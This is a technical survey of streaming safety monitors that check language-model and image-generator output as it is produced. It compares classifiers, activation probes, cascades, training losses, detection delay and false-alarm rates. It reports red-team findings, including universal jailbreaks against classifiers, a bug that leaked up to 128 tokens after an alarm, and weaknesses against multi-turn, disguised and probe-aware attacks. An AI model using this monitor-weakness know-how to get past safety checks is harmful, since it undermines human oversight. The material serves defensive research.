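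On a sample of the prompts from these tests, the attack success rate was about 14 percent with safety training alone, 2 percent with the input classifier added and 0.5 percent with both classifiers. The input classifier therefore accounted for most of the reduction, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of the remaining successful attacks. A more usable version blocked over 95 percent of automated attacks, raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug-bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against this first generation of classifiers.

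### Constitutional Classifiers++

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a cheaper successor that differs in almost every part.

#### Reading the answer next to the request

Some answers look harmless on their own and can be recognised as harmful only when read with the request. The new design therefore uses an exchange classifier, which first assesses the request and then rereads it with the growing answer after each new batch of tokens. Instead of training a new model, the team used their existing input classifier, which they found worked well when also given the output. It was larger than the old output classifier, so monitoring took 50 percent more compute.

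Seeing the request makes the shortcut in HaloGuard's first training run possible, but not inevitable. A monitor needs training examples in which the same request gets both a safe and an unsafe answer.

#### A probe on all layers

Most of the reduction in computation comes from a linear probe. At each token, the probe computes a score zₜ from the model's activations, joined across all layers into one long list. The protected model has already computed the activations, so the only extra work is to multiply them by the probe's weights and add up the results. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that Cunningham and colleagues use as an example, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

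On a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the attack success rate was about 1.4 percent when the probe used all layers and higher when it used fewer. The probe did better than the smaller of two external classifiers and almost as well as one built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the monitor raised an alarm at any point in the answer, however much harmful text had already appeared, and they note that this may understate the success rate.

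#### Averaging over 16 tokens

During training, the probe's score is the average over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅)/16

Averaging the scores over a window of tokens keeps a single odd word from triggering an alarm. If one token scores +8 and the 15 around it score −2, the average is about −1.4, still on the harmless side. Averaging also delays detection. If the scores jump from −2 to +2 when harm begins, the 16-token average takes eight tokens to reach zero. In the tests, windows of around 16 tokens let fewer attacks through than shorter or longer ones. In use, the software replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

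#### A loss that spares harmless openings

The new loss still compares every position with the label of the whole exchange, but it gives more weight to positions where the probe already suspects harm:

L = the sum over t of wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / (the sum of exp(z̄/τ) over all positions)

The weights add up to 1. The temperature τ, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Two invented responses with four positions each show the effect:

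| Response | Averaged scores | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but only in the second half | −4, −4, 3, 3 | 2.03 | 0.05 |
| Harmless, with one false spike | −4, −4, 3, −4 | 0.78 | 3.04 |

In the upper row, the probe scores the positions as it should, but equal weights increase its loss for doing so. With softmax weights, the two harmless positions have a combined weight of less than 0.001, so scoring them as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. In the lower row, nearly all the weight falls on the mistake. The probe also can't avoid the loss by scoring everything low. If it gave −4 to all four positions of the harmful response, the weights would be equal and the loss would be 4.02.

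When a harmless opening occurs in both safe and unsafe responses, the later harmful text takes up nearly all the weight in the unsafe ones. The safe ones have no such text, so the opening keeps a substantial share of the weight, and training pushes its score down. The opening's score therefore no longer settles at a compromise of 0.5, even though nobody has marked where the harm begins.

Cunningham and colleagues found that averaging and weighting each helped, and that the combination worked best, beating both the cumulative maximum and the blended version from the first system. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, independently compares monitors trained on the same data and hidden states, changing only the training method. It uses AUC to measure how well the scores separate harmful tokens from harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over three test sets, equal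 weights averaged 0.923 and the softmax-weighted loss averaged 0.948.

SingProbe points out that the weights depend on the monitor's own scores, which are close to random at the start of training, so a harmless token with an accidentally high score can get too much weight. SingProbe therefore keeps the weights nearly equal until the scores have spread out. It also reached 0.948 on tokens, so the weakness seems to matter little for tokens, though the F1 for whole responses rose from 86.5 to 87.3 percent.

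#### When to ask the larger classifier

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange, and when its score exceeds a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined score is −0.25, so a low score from the larger classifier can outweigh a high score from the probe. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On red-team exchanges, the scores of the probe and the external classifier were less correlated than the scores of two external classifiers.

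The cost of such a cascade is easy to work out. If the first monitor costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a share e of exchanges goes to the second, then

cost = c₁ + e · c₂

Before adding the probe, the team tried a small language model as the first stage. It used about a third as much compute as the second stage and escalated about 10 percent of traffic, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times c₂. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5 percent, for a total of about 0.055 times c₂. This is about an eighth as much, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. The first stage can raise many false alarms because users don't notice when they are escalated. But its threshold for escalating has to be low, because the second stage never examines what the first one misses.

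*PGuard* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for models that handle text and images. A monitor scores tokens on all traffic and passes flagged content to a slower guard that reasons before deciding.

### How well the cascade held up

Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which a system normally scores conversations without acting on them. The system flagged 0.05 percent of traffic, or about one in every 110 escalated exchanges. The flagged exchanges include any real attacks, so at most 0.05 percent of exchanges were false alarms.

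The team also paid red-teamers to attack four successive systems. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Monitoring cost, relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Found per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
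|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and well supported, although part of it comes from newer models and better engineering. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1 percent to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4.

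The improvement in refusals depends on which system is the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025. But Cunningham and colleagues' own later build of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

The evidence of robustness is weaker than the rates suggest, because the final rate is based on a single vulnerability. If the last system had been as vulnerable as the first, 198,000 queries would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. This calculation assumes that discoveries are independent and that the older rate is exact. For the last two systems, the team also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave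 participants sample questions with the grading criteria, which probably made attacks easier to develop and so makes the low count more impressive.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one successful attack, which took 30 hours to develop, but no universal jailbreak. In the bounty programme, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade that elicited answers fully as detailed as an unguarded model's. However, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that nobody wins is therefore weak evidence that no such attack exists.

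### Finding out where the harm begins

Anthropic's loss never needs to know which token is the first harmful one. Other developers have tried to supply that information directly.

#### Labelling words

Li and colleagues built a dataset called FineHarm, which has 29,000 prompt-response pairs with a label for every token. A language model first labelled each sentence as harmful or benign. Software then labelled the nouns, verbs and other content words in harmful sentences as harmful, and every other word as benign. The researchers had also tried asking a language model to pick out the harmful words, and comparing a safety-trained model's token probabilities with those of an uncensored one, but neither method gave sensible labels. In the harmful responses to harmful prompts, 46 percent of sentences and 33 percent of words were labelled harmful.

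They used these labels to train the Streaming Content Monitor, which scores each token as it arrives and stops the response once k tokens have scored as harmful. The training loss has three parts: one for the tokens, one for the response as a whole, and one that ties the two together. The last is

−log(1 − h + h · m)

where h is the predicted probability that the whole response is harmful and m is the highest token probability. If h is 0.9 and m only 0.1, this term is 1.66. If m rises to 0.9, it falls to 0.09. The monitor therefore can't call a response harmful without finding at least one harmful token in it. Only the token scorer remains in use after training.

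The 7-billion-parameter version reached an average F1 of 97.5 percent over the safe and harmful classes, compared with 78.6 percent for a classifier of the same size trained only on full texts. On average, it flagged a harmful response after 18 percent of the text. As k rose from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 84 to 98 percent and recall fell from about 99 to 91 percent.

The test set behind these results was labelled in the same way as the training data, and the SingProbe team found substantial noise in FineHarm's labels when they inspected them by hand. They argue that harm often lies in how words combine, so a single token may have no stable label. Their own benchmark labels prefixes that grow by one sentence at a time. It includes both safe openings that continue safely and openings that lead to harm, so a monitor can't score well just by reacting to the opening.

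The prompts in FineHarm are also a strong clue to whether a response is harmful. Nearly 99 percent of the harmful responses answer harmful prompts, while over 60 percent of the benign ones answer harmless prompts. Judging the prompt alone wouldn't produce an F1 of 97.5 percent, but relying partly on the prompt could help explain some of the monitor's very early alarms.

#### Sampling continuations, or building the turn in

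Another method is to sample several continuations of each prefix, as in the search for critical windows, and mark the earliest point from which most continuations are unsafe. The training data for the open monitor Qwen3Guard-Stream was labelled this way, with a language model confirming the result. The method takes a lot of computation, because every continuation has to be generated and judged. It also marks where an unsafe outcome becomes likely, which may be before any harmful text appears.

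Lenin and colleagues avoided searching for the turning point by constructing it. For about half the unsafe responses in a second training set of 106,043, they generated a safe opening and a harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harmful part began. Every unsafe response also had a safe counterpart for the same request. After training a copy of the monitor on this set, they averaged its weights with the original's. The average F1 over six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6 percent, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912.

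In two failed attempts, the monitor learned the wrong thing. Relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe, with no matching unsafe ones, halved the false-alarm rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the monitor began treating whole topics as safe. In the other attempt, different language models had written the safe and unsafe halves of each pair. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 13.9 to 88 percent, but F1 on the benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The monitor had probably learned, in part, to recognise which model wrote the text. The released version still missed 30 percent of the harmful responses on one benchmark, WildGuardTest.

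#### Estimating the onset from the monitor's own scores

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, start from ordinary whole-response labels and let the monitor work out the onset for itself. In the first pass through the training data, every token of a harmful response has the target 1. After each pass, the software looks at how the monitor's probability changed along the response, keeps only the rises, and scales them so that they add up to 1. The running total cₜ is an estimate of how much of the risk has appeared by token t. The next target is

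qₜ = β + (1 − β) · cₜ

where β falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and then 0 over five passes. Tokens in safe responses always have the target 0.

Suppose the probabilities on a harmful response are 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. The rises are 0.6 at the third token and 0.2 at the fourth, or 75 and 25 percent of the total, so c is 0, 0, 0.75 and 1. With β at 0.5, the new targets are 0.5, 0.5, 0.875 and 1. Once β reaches 0, training no longer pushes the monitor to flag the first two tokens.

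ADTGuard adds a network of 15.6 million parameters to a frozen language model. At each token, the network chooses four of the model's layers and reads their hidden states. When components were added one at a time, the refined targets gave the largest gain, raising F1 for monitoring during generation from 87.5 to 93.6 percent. The complete system made 137 false alarms and 10 misses when every token kept the response's label. The refined targets cut false alarms, which interrupt harmless answers, to 38 but raised misses to 31.

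This training risks circularity, since a monitor that reacts to the wrong words in the first pass will partly train itself to keep doing so. The F1 score can't detect this, because it measures whether any prefix triggered an alarm, not whether the alarm came at the right token. These component tests also used one dataset and one random seed. Wei and colleagues leave the softmax-weighted loss out of their main comparisons, so it's unclear whether estimating the onset works better than giving harmless openings little weight.

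### Inputs unlike the training data

Google DeepMind had a different problem with probes for its Gemini models, which was mainly how to combine scores over a long text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes read only the user's input, and the researchers did not test whether they could flag a response partway through, but the problem of combining scores also matters for a monitor following a long answer.

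Most of the probes were trained on short prompts and then tested on very long ones, in which a harmful request appeared alongside large amounts of ordinary code. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
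| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring token (MultiMax) | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging scores over the whole text fails because a harmful request of 200 tokens is about 0.02 percent of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely changes the average. An attention probe takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the hidden states, but hundreds of thousands of small weights can still add up. Taking the highest score avoids this problem, but a longer text has more tokens that might score high by accident. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average over each window of 10 tokens and uses the highest. Anthropic's probe is similar. It uses a 16-token window and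 raises an alarm whenever the score passes the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cut their test exchanges off at 20,000 tokens when analysing the probe, so that analysis doesn't show how well it works on much longer ones.

Training on long inputs also worked, but it took 22 times the computing resources because the stored hidden states no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. The probe's design mattered far more than its random starting point. The difference between the best and worst of the main designs was over 13 times the small gain from choosing the best of 100 starting points.

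No design did well on everything. The selected probe missed 26 percent of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42 percent of those disguised by another language model. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14 and 21 percent, respectively. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

They also recommend a cascade, but in theirs the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and a larger model judges only the cases in between. Anthropic's rule sends all high scores to the larger classifier, which costs more when attacks are common but gives every suspected user a second check. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the larger model, the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work with Gemini.

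It remains unclear how well probes withstand attacks aimed at the probe itself. Anthropic argues that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than a model's final output. Its red-teamers attacked a system that included a probe, but they used the ordinary interface and couldn't see the probe's scores. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), which develops a related kind of streaming probe, says that its evaluation does not fully cover attackers who know about the probe and optimise against it. It also says that in a long conversation, legitimate discussion among experts can be hard to tell apart from persistent malicious intent.

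## Delay and false alarms when text is released as it is written

An accurate monitor can still raise its alarm too late. Chat services usually send each token to the user moments after the model writes it, and stopping the model doesn't take back what the service has already sent. The number of harmful tokens that reach the user is roughly

detection delay + reaction lag − buffer

or zero if the result is negative. The reaction lag is the number of tokens the service sends between the alarm and the actual stop. The buffer is the number it deliberately holds back. With a delay of 7 tokens, a lag of 3 and no buffer, the user sees 10 harmful tokens, or seven or eight words. A 10-token buffer would have hidden them all.

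While red-teaming Anthropic's prototype, Sharma and colleagues found a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after an alarm. Many chat answers are not much longer than that, so such a reaction lag can reveal most of an answer.

### Check first, hold back or retract

The safest choice is to generate and check the whole answer before displaying it. Lenin and colleagues point out that this gives up the advantage of streaming. At 50 tokens per second, a user would wait ten seconds before seeing any of a 500-token answer.

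A service can instead check each token just before releasing it. This causes no noticeable delay as long as the monitor keeps pace with the generator. Lenin and colleagues' monitor takes 23.7 milliseconds to process one new token from each of 64 simultaneous answers, or about 42 tokens per second for each answer. A faster generator would have to wait unless the monitor processed several tokens at a time. Checking first hides only the token that triggers the alarm, so if the monitor needs seven harmful tokens to recognise the harm, the user has already seen six.

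Holding back each sentence until it is complete gives the monitor more text to judge before the user sees any of it. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that releases each sentence only after a monitor has approved it, while the generator writes the next one. These "sentences" are short stretches between punctuation marks, about 10 tokens each, so an average 160-token answer has 16. Each check takes 36 milliseconds, so pausing the generator for every check would add 576 milliseconds to the answer. Because the monitor and generator run in parallel, checking adds only 36 milliseconds at generation speeds of 20 to 160 tokens per second. The user must also wait for the first full sentence, which takes half a second at 20 tokens per second. Yu and colleagues calculated these times by replaying stored answers, not by measuring a live service.

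The advantage shrinks once the generator can write a sentence in less time than the monitor needs to check one. At 320 tokens per second, the extra time rises to 102.5 milliseconds. At 1,000 tokens per second, roughly the speed of Inception's Mercury models, the same arithmetic gives about 426 milliseconds for an answer that takes 160 milliseconds to write. Finishing the answer and checking it once would then be quicker, taking 196 milliseconds in total.

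A service can also show text immediately and delete it if an alarm follows. This may be enough for users who don't want to see the text. People read about four words per second, so if text appears at 50 tokens per second, deleting it within a second or two removes most of a passage before the user reads it. But deletion does little to stop someone who wants the harmful information, because a simple script can save each token as it arrives.

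How to respond to an alarm is a separate choice. Lenin and colleagues mention stopping the answer, replacing the rest with a safe completion, and letting the answer finish but sending it for review. Letting it finish makes a false alarm almost harmless to the user, but it doesn't prevent the user from seeing harmful text.

### Repeated checks

Every check is another chance to interrupt a harmless answer. If each check has a false-alarm probability p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

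1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of a false alarm on each check, p, is 0.01 percent, running 1,000 checks per answer flags 9.5 percent of harmless answers, and running 16 flags 0.16 percent. To flag only 1 percent of harmless answers with 1,000 checks each, p would have to be about 0.001 percent, or one false alarm in 100,000 checks.

This comparison overstates the advantage of checking by sentence, because the two answers differ in length. Yu and colleagues' average answer has 160 tokens and 16 sentence checks. Checking every token in answers of that length would flag 1.6 percent of them, ten times as many as checking by sentence.

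Real checks are also far from independent, since each covers nearly the same text as the one before. *PGuard*, a paper from Alibaba, measured how long high scores last. In about 93 percent of the answers flagged by a monitor that keeps a running summary of earlier tokens, the score stayed above 0.5 for at least 50 tokens in a row. For monitors that judged each position separately, the figure was 60 to 69 percent. If false alarms also came in runs of 50 tokens, a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent per token would affect only 0.2 percent of 1,000-token answers, instead of the 9.5 percent expected if checks were independent.

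The false-alarm rate per answer therefore can't be calculated from the rate per check. Developers instead run the monitor over many complete safe answers, record the highest score in each, and choose a threshold that only, say, 1 percent of the answers exceed. This accounts for the correlation between checks, but only for answers like those in the sample. Longer answers contain more tokens that might score high, so they need their own threshold or at least a separate test.

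Another precaution is to require more than one high score. Lenin and colleagues' monitor raises an alarm if two tokens in a row reach a probability of 0.70, or if a single token reaches 0.975. Requiring a longer run would prevent more false alarms, but the monitor could never flag a harmful answer of one or two words. Lenin and colleagues warn that a rule that requires a longer run can still score well on benchmarks, where very short harmful answers are rare.

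A monitor that checks less often can still raise many false alarms. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested one that checks an answer after each sentence. At a threshold of 0.5, which the developers chose for early detection, it interrupted 28.5 percent of harmless answers.

### How much delay tests have found

Other developers most often compare their monitors with Qwen3Guard-Stream, from Alibaba's Qwen team. It is a separate language model, available with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters, that labels each token safe, unsafe or controversial. The "controversial" label is for content that some policies allow and others forbid, and the operator decides how to treat it. The monitor raises an alarm only after flagging two tokens in a row. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), it is only about two points less accurate than a sister model that reads complete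 answers.

To measure detection delay, the Qwen team asked people to mark the first sentence in which an answer became unsafe or controversial. They chose sentences because annotators often disagree about individual tokens. In 86.0 percent of the 813 answers with consistent labels, the monitor's first alarm fell in the marked sentence. Another 569 examples included the model's reasoning, which is longer and less orderly. The monitor detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in 66.8 percent of them. Neither test contains safe answers, so the results don't show how many false alarms come with this speed.

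In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) retested the 0.6-billion-parameter version on the same 813 answers and compared it with SingProbe, Ant Group's hidden-state probe, and with their own monitor, ToRA. They set two thresholds for each monitor, one that limited false alarms to 5 percent of 1,703 safe answers and one that limited them to 1 percent.

When a model writes for a single user, most of the time goes into loading its weights from memory, and the processor is mostly idle. ToRA uses this spare capacity to run a second computation through the upper half of the model while those weights are loaded, with small trained adjustments that turn it into a safety classifier. ToRA also reuses the generator's stored results for earlier tokens, and it doesn't change the generator's output.

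| | Qwen3Guard-Stream | SingProbe | ToRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers detected, 5% false alarms | 84.7% | 71.8% | 83.6% |
| First alarm in the unsafe part, 5% | 77.1% | 61.5% | 75.6% |
| Median delay, 5% | 7 tokens | 7 tokens | 5 tokens |
| Unsafe answers detected, 1% false alarms | 61.0% | 48.5% | 59.5% |
| First alarm in the unsafe part, 1% | 43.3% | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| Median delay, 1% | 17 tokens | 12 tokens | 8.3 tokens |
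| Extra time per token | 85.9% | 1.6% | 3.5% |

The typical delay is short at either threshold, at most about a dozen words. Missed unsafe answers are the larger problem. Lowering the false alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent reduced each monitor's detection rate by 23 or 24 percentage points, and at 1 percent even the best monitor missed 39 percent of unsafe answers. The median delays must exclude these misses, because SingProbe has a median at 1 percent even though it detected fewer than half of the unsafe answers. A monitor that catches only the obvious cases can therefore appear fast.

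ToRA's speed depends on training labels that mark where harm begins. In a single trial without those labels, it still detected 85.0 percent of unsafe answers at the 5 percent setting, but the median delay rose from 5 to 25 tokens. The labels came from Qwen3Guard-Stream, one of the monitors ToRA was compared with, whose developers also built the test. The ranking changes on SingStreamBench, a set of 210 answers from the SingProbe team. There, SingProbe reaches an AUC of 98.6 (100 is perfect), ahead of Qwen3Guard-Stream at 94.5 and ToRA at 92.8. The language model that marked where harm begins in that benchmark also labelled SingProbe's training data. Neither test settles which monitor is best, because each favours the monitor whose developers built it.

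The thresholds didn't carry over well to other data. On safe answers from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, the 5 percent thresholds produced false-alarm rates of 8.6 percent for Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8.3 percent for ToRA and 4.8 percent for SingProbe. Some of SingProbe's lower detection rate may therefore reflect a stricter threshold in practice.

Zibakhsh and colleagues measured ToRA's low overhead with a very small generator serving one user on one graphics card, as on a personal computer. A commercial service handles many users at once, which leaves less idle capacity. Its generator is also usually much larger than its monitor, so a separate monitor would add proportionally less overhead than the 85.9 percent in the table.

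### Every token, every tenth token or every sentence

A monitor can read every token without giving a verdict on each one. PGuard, a classifier that reads the generator's hidden states, updates its running summary at every token but normally calculates a risk score only at every tenth. An alarm can therefore come up to nine tokens later than if every token were scored. With a 9-billion-parameter generator, scoring less often reduced the slowdown from 4.2 to 2.0 percent. *Stop Early, Spend Less* (2026) also treats the frequency of checks as adjustable. Its probe reads a single middle layer of the generator and takes less than a millisecond per token, but loses some accuracy.

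For a 160-token answer, PGuard and SentGuard both make about 16 checks, so they have about the same number of chances to raise a false alarm. PGuard checks every tenth token, which may fall in the middle of a phrase, as in "you should never mix", whereas SentGuard checks at the end of a sentence, when the statement is complete. A service can hold back text with either method, but Yu and colleagues build this into their design, so users see none of a harmful sentence if the monitor detects it at once.

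Averaged over five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged 90.5 percent of unsafe answers within the first two sentences and 7.41 percent of safe answers at some point. Yu and colleagues built one of the benchmarks, StreamSafe, and trained SentGuard on data from the same source. On the other four, SentGuard flagged an average of 90.7 percent of unsafe answers that early, compared with 77.8 percent for the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream, so its advantage doesn't depend on StreamSafe. The false-alarm rates on those four were 8.1 percent for SentGuard and 8.5 percent for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Qwen3Guard-Stream judges every token and SentGuard judges every sentence, so if checks were independent, Qwen3Guard-Stream should raise far more false alarms. The two monitors also differ in size and training, but one would expect similar rates if the checks were highly correlated.

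PGuard flagged 86.3 percent of the unsafe answers it detected within the first tenth of the text, though it scored every token for this test. This result, SentGuard's, and the 18 percent that Li and colleagues report for their monitor are all measured from the start of the answer, regardless of where the harm begins. An alarm raised too early, on text that was still harmless, would therefore improve all three results.

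### Sensitive but harmless text

The usual objection to streaming monitors is that they judge text without knowing how it continues. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that blocks an answer at the word "overdose" when the answer is about preventing one. A monitor that reads the finished text can use the rest of the sentence.

It is unclear how often this happens because measurements vary widely. Wang, Shen and colleagues put the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream in front of GPT-4o and tested the pair on a difficult subset of OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. They found that 22.66 percent of these prompts were wrongly refused. In PGuard's tests, the same monitor flagged only 0.13 percent of responses on OR-Bench. The first figure comes from harder prompts and may include GPT-4o's own refusals, while the second counts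 only responses that the monitor flagged.

FreoStream's solution is to anticipate the continuation. It starts with the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream. When the monitor flags a token, a second copy of it, with extra training, does three things:

1. It writes a short prediction of how the answer will continue.
2. It reasons about whether the text so far and the predicted continuation are safe together.
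3. It gives its own verdict.

The system stops the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe". Wang, Shen and colleagues tested it on four public collections of harmless but sensitive prompts, all built by other researchers, and used GPT-5 to judge whether the system had wrongly refused. The average rate of wrong refusals fell from 28.37 to 7.20 percent with GPT-4o as the generator, and from 19.38 to 9.37 percent with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Without the second check, the rate with GPT-4o was 28.71 percent, so the improvement comes almost entirely from that check. The check raised the attack success rate only slightly, from 12.03 to 12.51 percent.

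It's less clear that predicting the future helps, because the comparison removes the prediction and the reasoning together. Any second opinion would reduce false alarms if both verdicts had to agree. A larger monitor also helps without any prediction, although the paper gives two different average rates of wrong refusals for the 8-billion-parameter version, 11.41 and 16.73 percent.

The second check also delays stopping an answer, because generation continues while the second copy reasons. The second copy can use up to 1,024 tokens to reason. If this takes one second and the service displays 100 tokens per second, the user sees another 100 tokens before the answer is stopped. A service could pause the display during the second check, so that a false alarm would only briefly delay the answer instead of ending it.

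*AERIC* (2026) argues that the generator's hidden states contain some information about the continuation that isn't in the text so far. Its monitor checks whether those states are moving away from the pattern of safe answers to similar prompts. The monitor separated safe from unsafe dialogue better than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, and it doesn't have to write out a prediction first.

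Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, blame the training instead. They argue that monitors trained on token labels learn to react to individual words, and that a model trained to judge complete answers already has what it needs to judge unfinished ones. To extract this, they use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at a time. For each feature j, they record its highest value in every answer of a labelled sample and calculate

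sⱼ = (mean in unsafe answers − mean in safe answers) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

A feature that peaks at 6 on average in unsafe answers and 1 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, scores (6 − 1)/(2 + 0.5) = 2. The monitor keeps the highest-scoring features, typically 32. At each token, it multiplies each feature's current value by its score, adds up the results and stops the answer if the total passes a threshold. The method needs labels only for whole answers.

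On three public benchmarks of responses, NExT-Guard reached an average F1 of 84.3, compared with 77.0 for the best competing streaming monitor. Nearly all of the gain comes from one benchmark, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 against 63.7. On another, BeaverTails, it scored lower, 81.2 against 84.6. Fang and colleagues also built a timing test of 300 answers in which people had marked the harmful tokens. The distribution of NExT-Guard's first alarms was much like that of the points where the harmful content began, while Qwen3Guard-Stream and Li and colleagues' monitor tended to stop answers too early. Matching distributions don't prove that each alarm came at the right place, and the researchers chose answers in which the harmful part was easy to locate.

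A retest by the PGuard team was much less favourable. Over eight benchmarks, NExT-Guard's average F1 for responses was 63.4, and it flagged 44.13 percent of harmless responses to sensitive prompts. The PGuard team were testing a competitor and had to choose its threshold themselves, because Fang and colleagues had published no official setting. They also applied it to an ordinary language model instead of one trained to judge safety. But on the three benchmarks that Fang and colleagues had used, the retest gave F1 scores of 77 to 80, not far below the 80 to 85 that Fang and colleagues report for the same model. The lowest scores were 17.9 on XSTest and 40.4 on WildGuardMix. By Lenin and colleagues' count, only about one response in six is unsafe in the test sets drawn from those two, compared with about half in the other three, so false alarms lower the F1 score much more on those two.

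## Detecting an unsafe image before it is finished

Users usually see nothing until an image is complete, so a monitor that runs during generation has time to intervene. But a noisy latent is harder to interpret than a partial text response.

Services can also check the prompt beforehand or the finished picture afterwards. A prompt filter is fast, but the prompt alone doesn't determine which picture the model will produce. In *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, Liu, Zhang and Long (2026) used the generator Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) to make ten pictures from each of 7,640 prompts on unsafe themes, changing only the starting noise. About 90 percent of the prompts led to at least one unsafe picture, but only 54 percent of all the pictures were unsafe. A prompt filter gives the same result for all ten pictures from a prompt, so it is bound to be wrong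 about many of them. In *InGuard*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt filter that caught 98 percent of the requests from which the generator Z-Image-Turbo made an unsafe picture, but also flagged 39 percent of the requests that led to a safe one.

A filter that checks the finished picture avoids this problem, but it can run only after generation is complete. Running the same filter earlier doesn't help because it takes three colour values per pixel, whereas a latent has different channels (four in the original Stable Diffusion) whose values aren't colours. Decoding the latent first gives a noisy picture, and the filter was trained only on clean ones.

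*FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested three existing models on rough pictures decoded at step 20 of 50 from nine generators. Falconsai's image filter flagged every picture as unsafe, so it was right about half the time. LlavaGuard, a model built to judge image safety, caught none of the unsafe pictures from two generators and 96 percent of those from another. The paper reports at least one impossible result, a precision of 2 percent with a recall of 100 percent on a set that was half unsafe. Still, the results show fairly clearly that a filter trained on clean pictures gives nearly arbitrary verdicts on noisy ones.

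### Turning the latent into a rough picture

FlowGuard, the monitor that Yang, Pan and colleagues built, makes its own small picture partway through. It replaces the generator's decoder with a linear formula:

rough picture = W · z + b

Here z is the current latent, and W and b are chosen to bring the result as close as possible to the real decoder's output. The smallest version has 12 parameters, presumably one for each pairing of four latent channels with three colours. Each colour at each point is then a weighted sum of the latent's values there. The 128-by-128-pixel picture is blurred and off-colour, but people and objects are recognisable. A hundred example pairs are enough to fit the formula, although the main experiments used 2,000 per generator.

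The rough picture still contains the latent's noise, so FlowGuard smooths it with a low-pass filter, which keeps broad shapes and discards fine detail. Averaging 16 neighbouring pixels, for example, cuts independent noise to a quarter but barely changes a large shape. A vision transformer, a standard type of image classifier, then estimates the probability that the finished picture will be unsafe.

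The stopping algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a latent of pure noise and set the verdict to "safe".
2. Run one denoising step.
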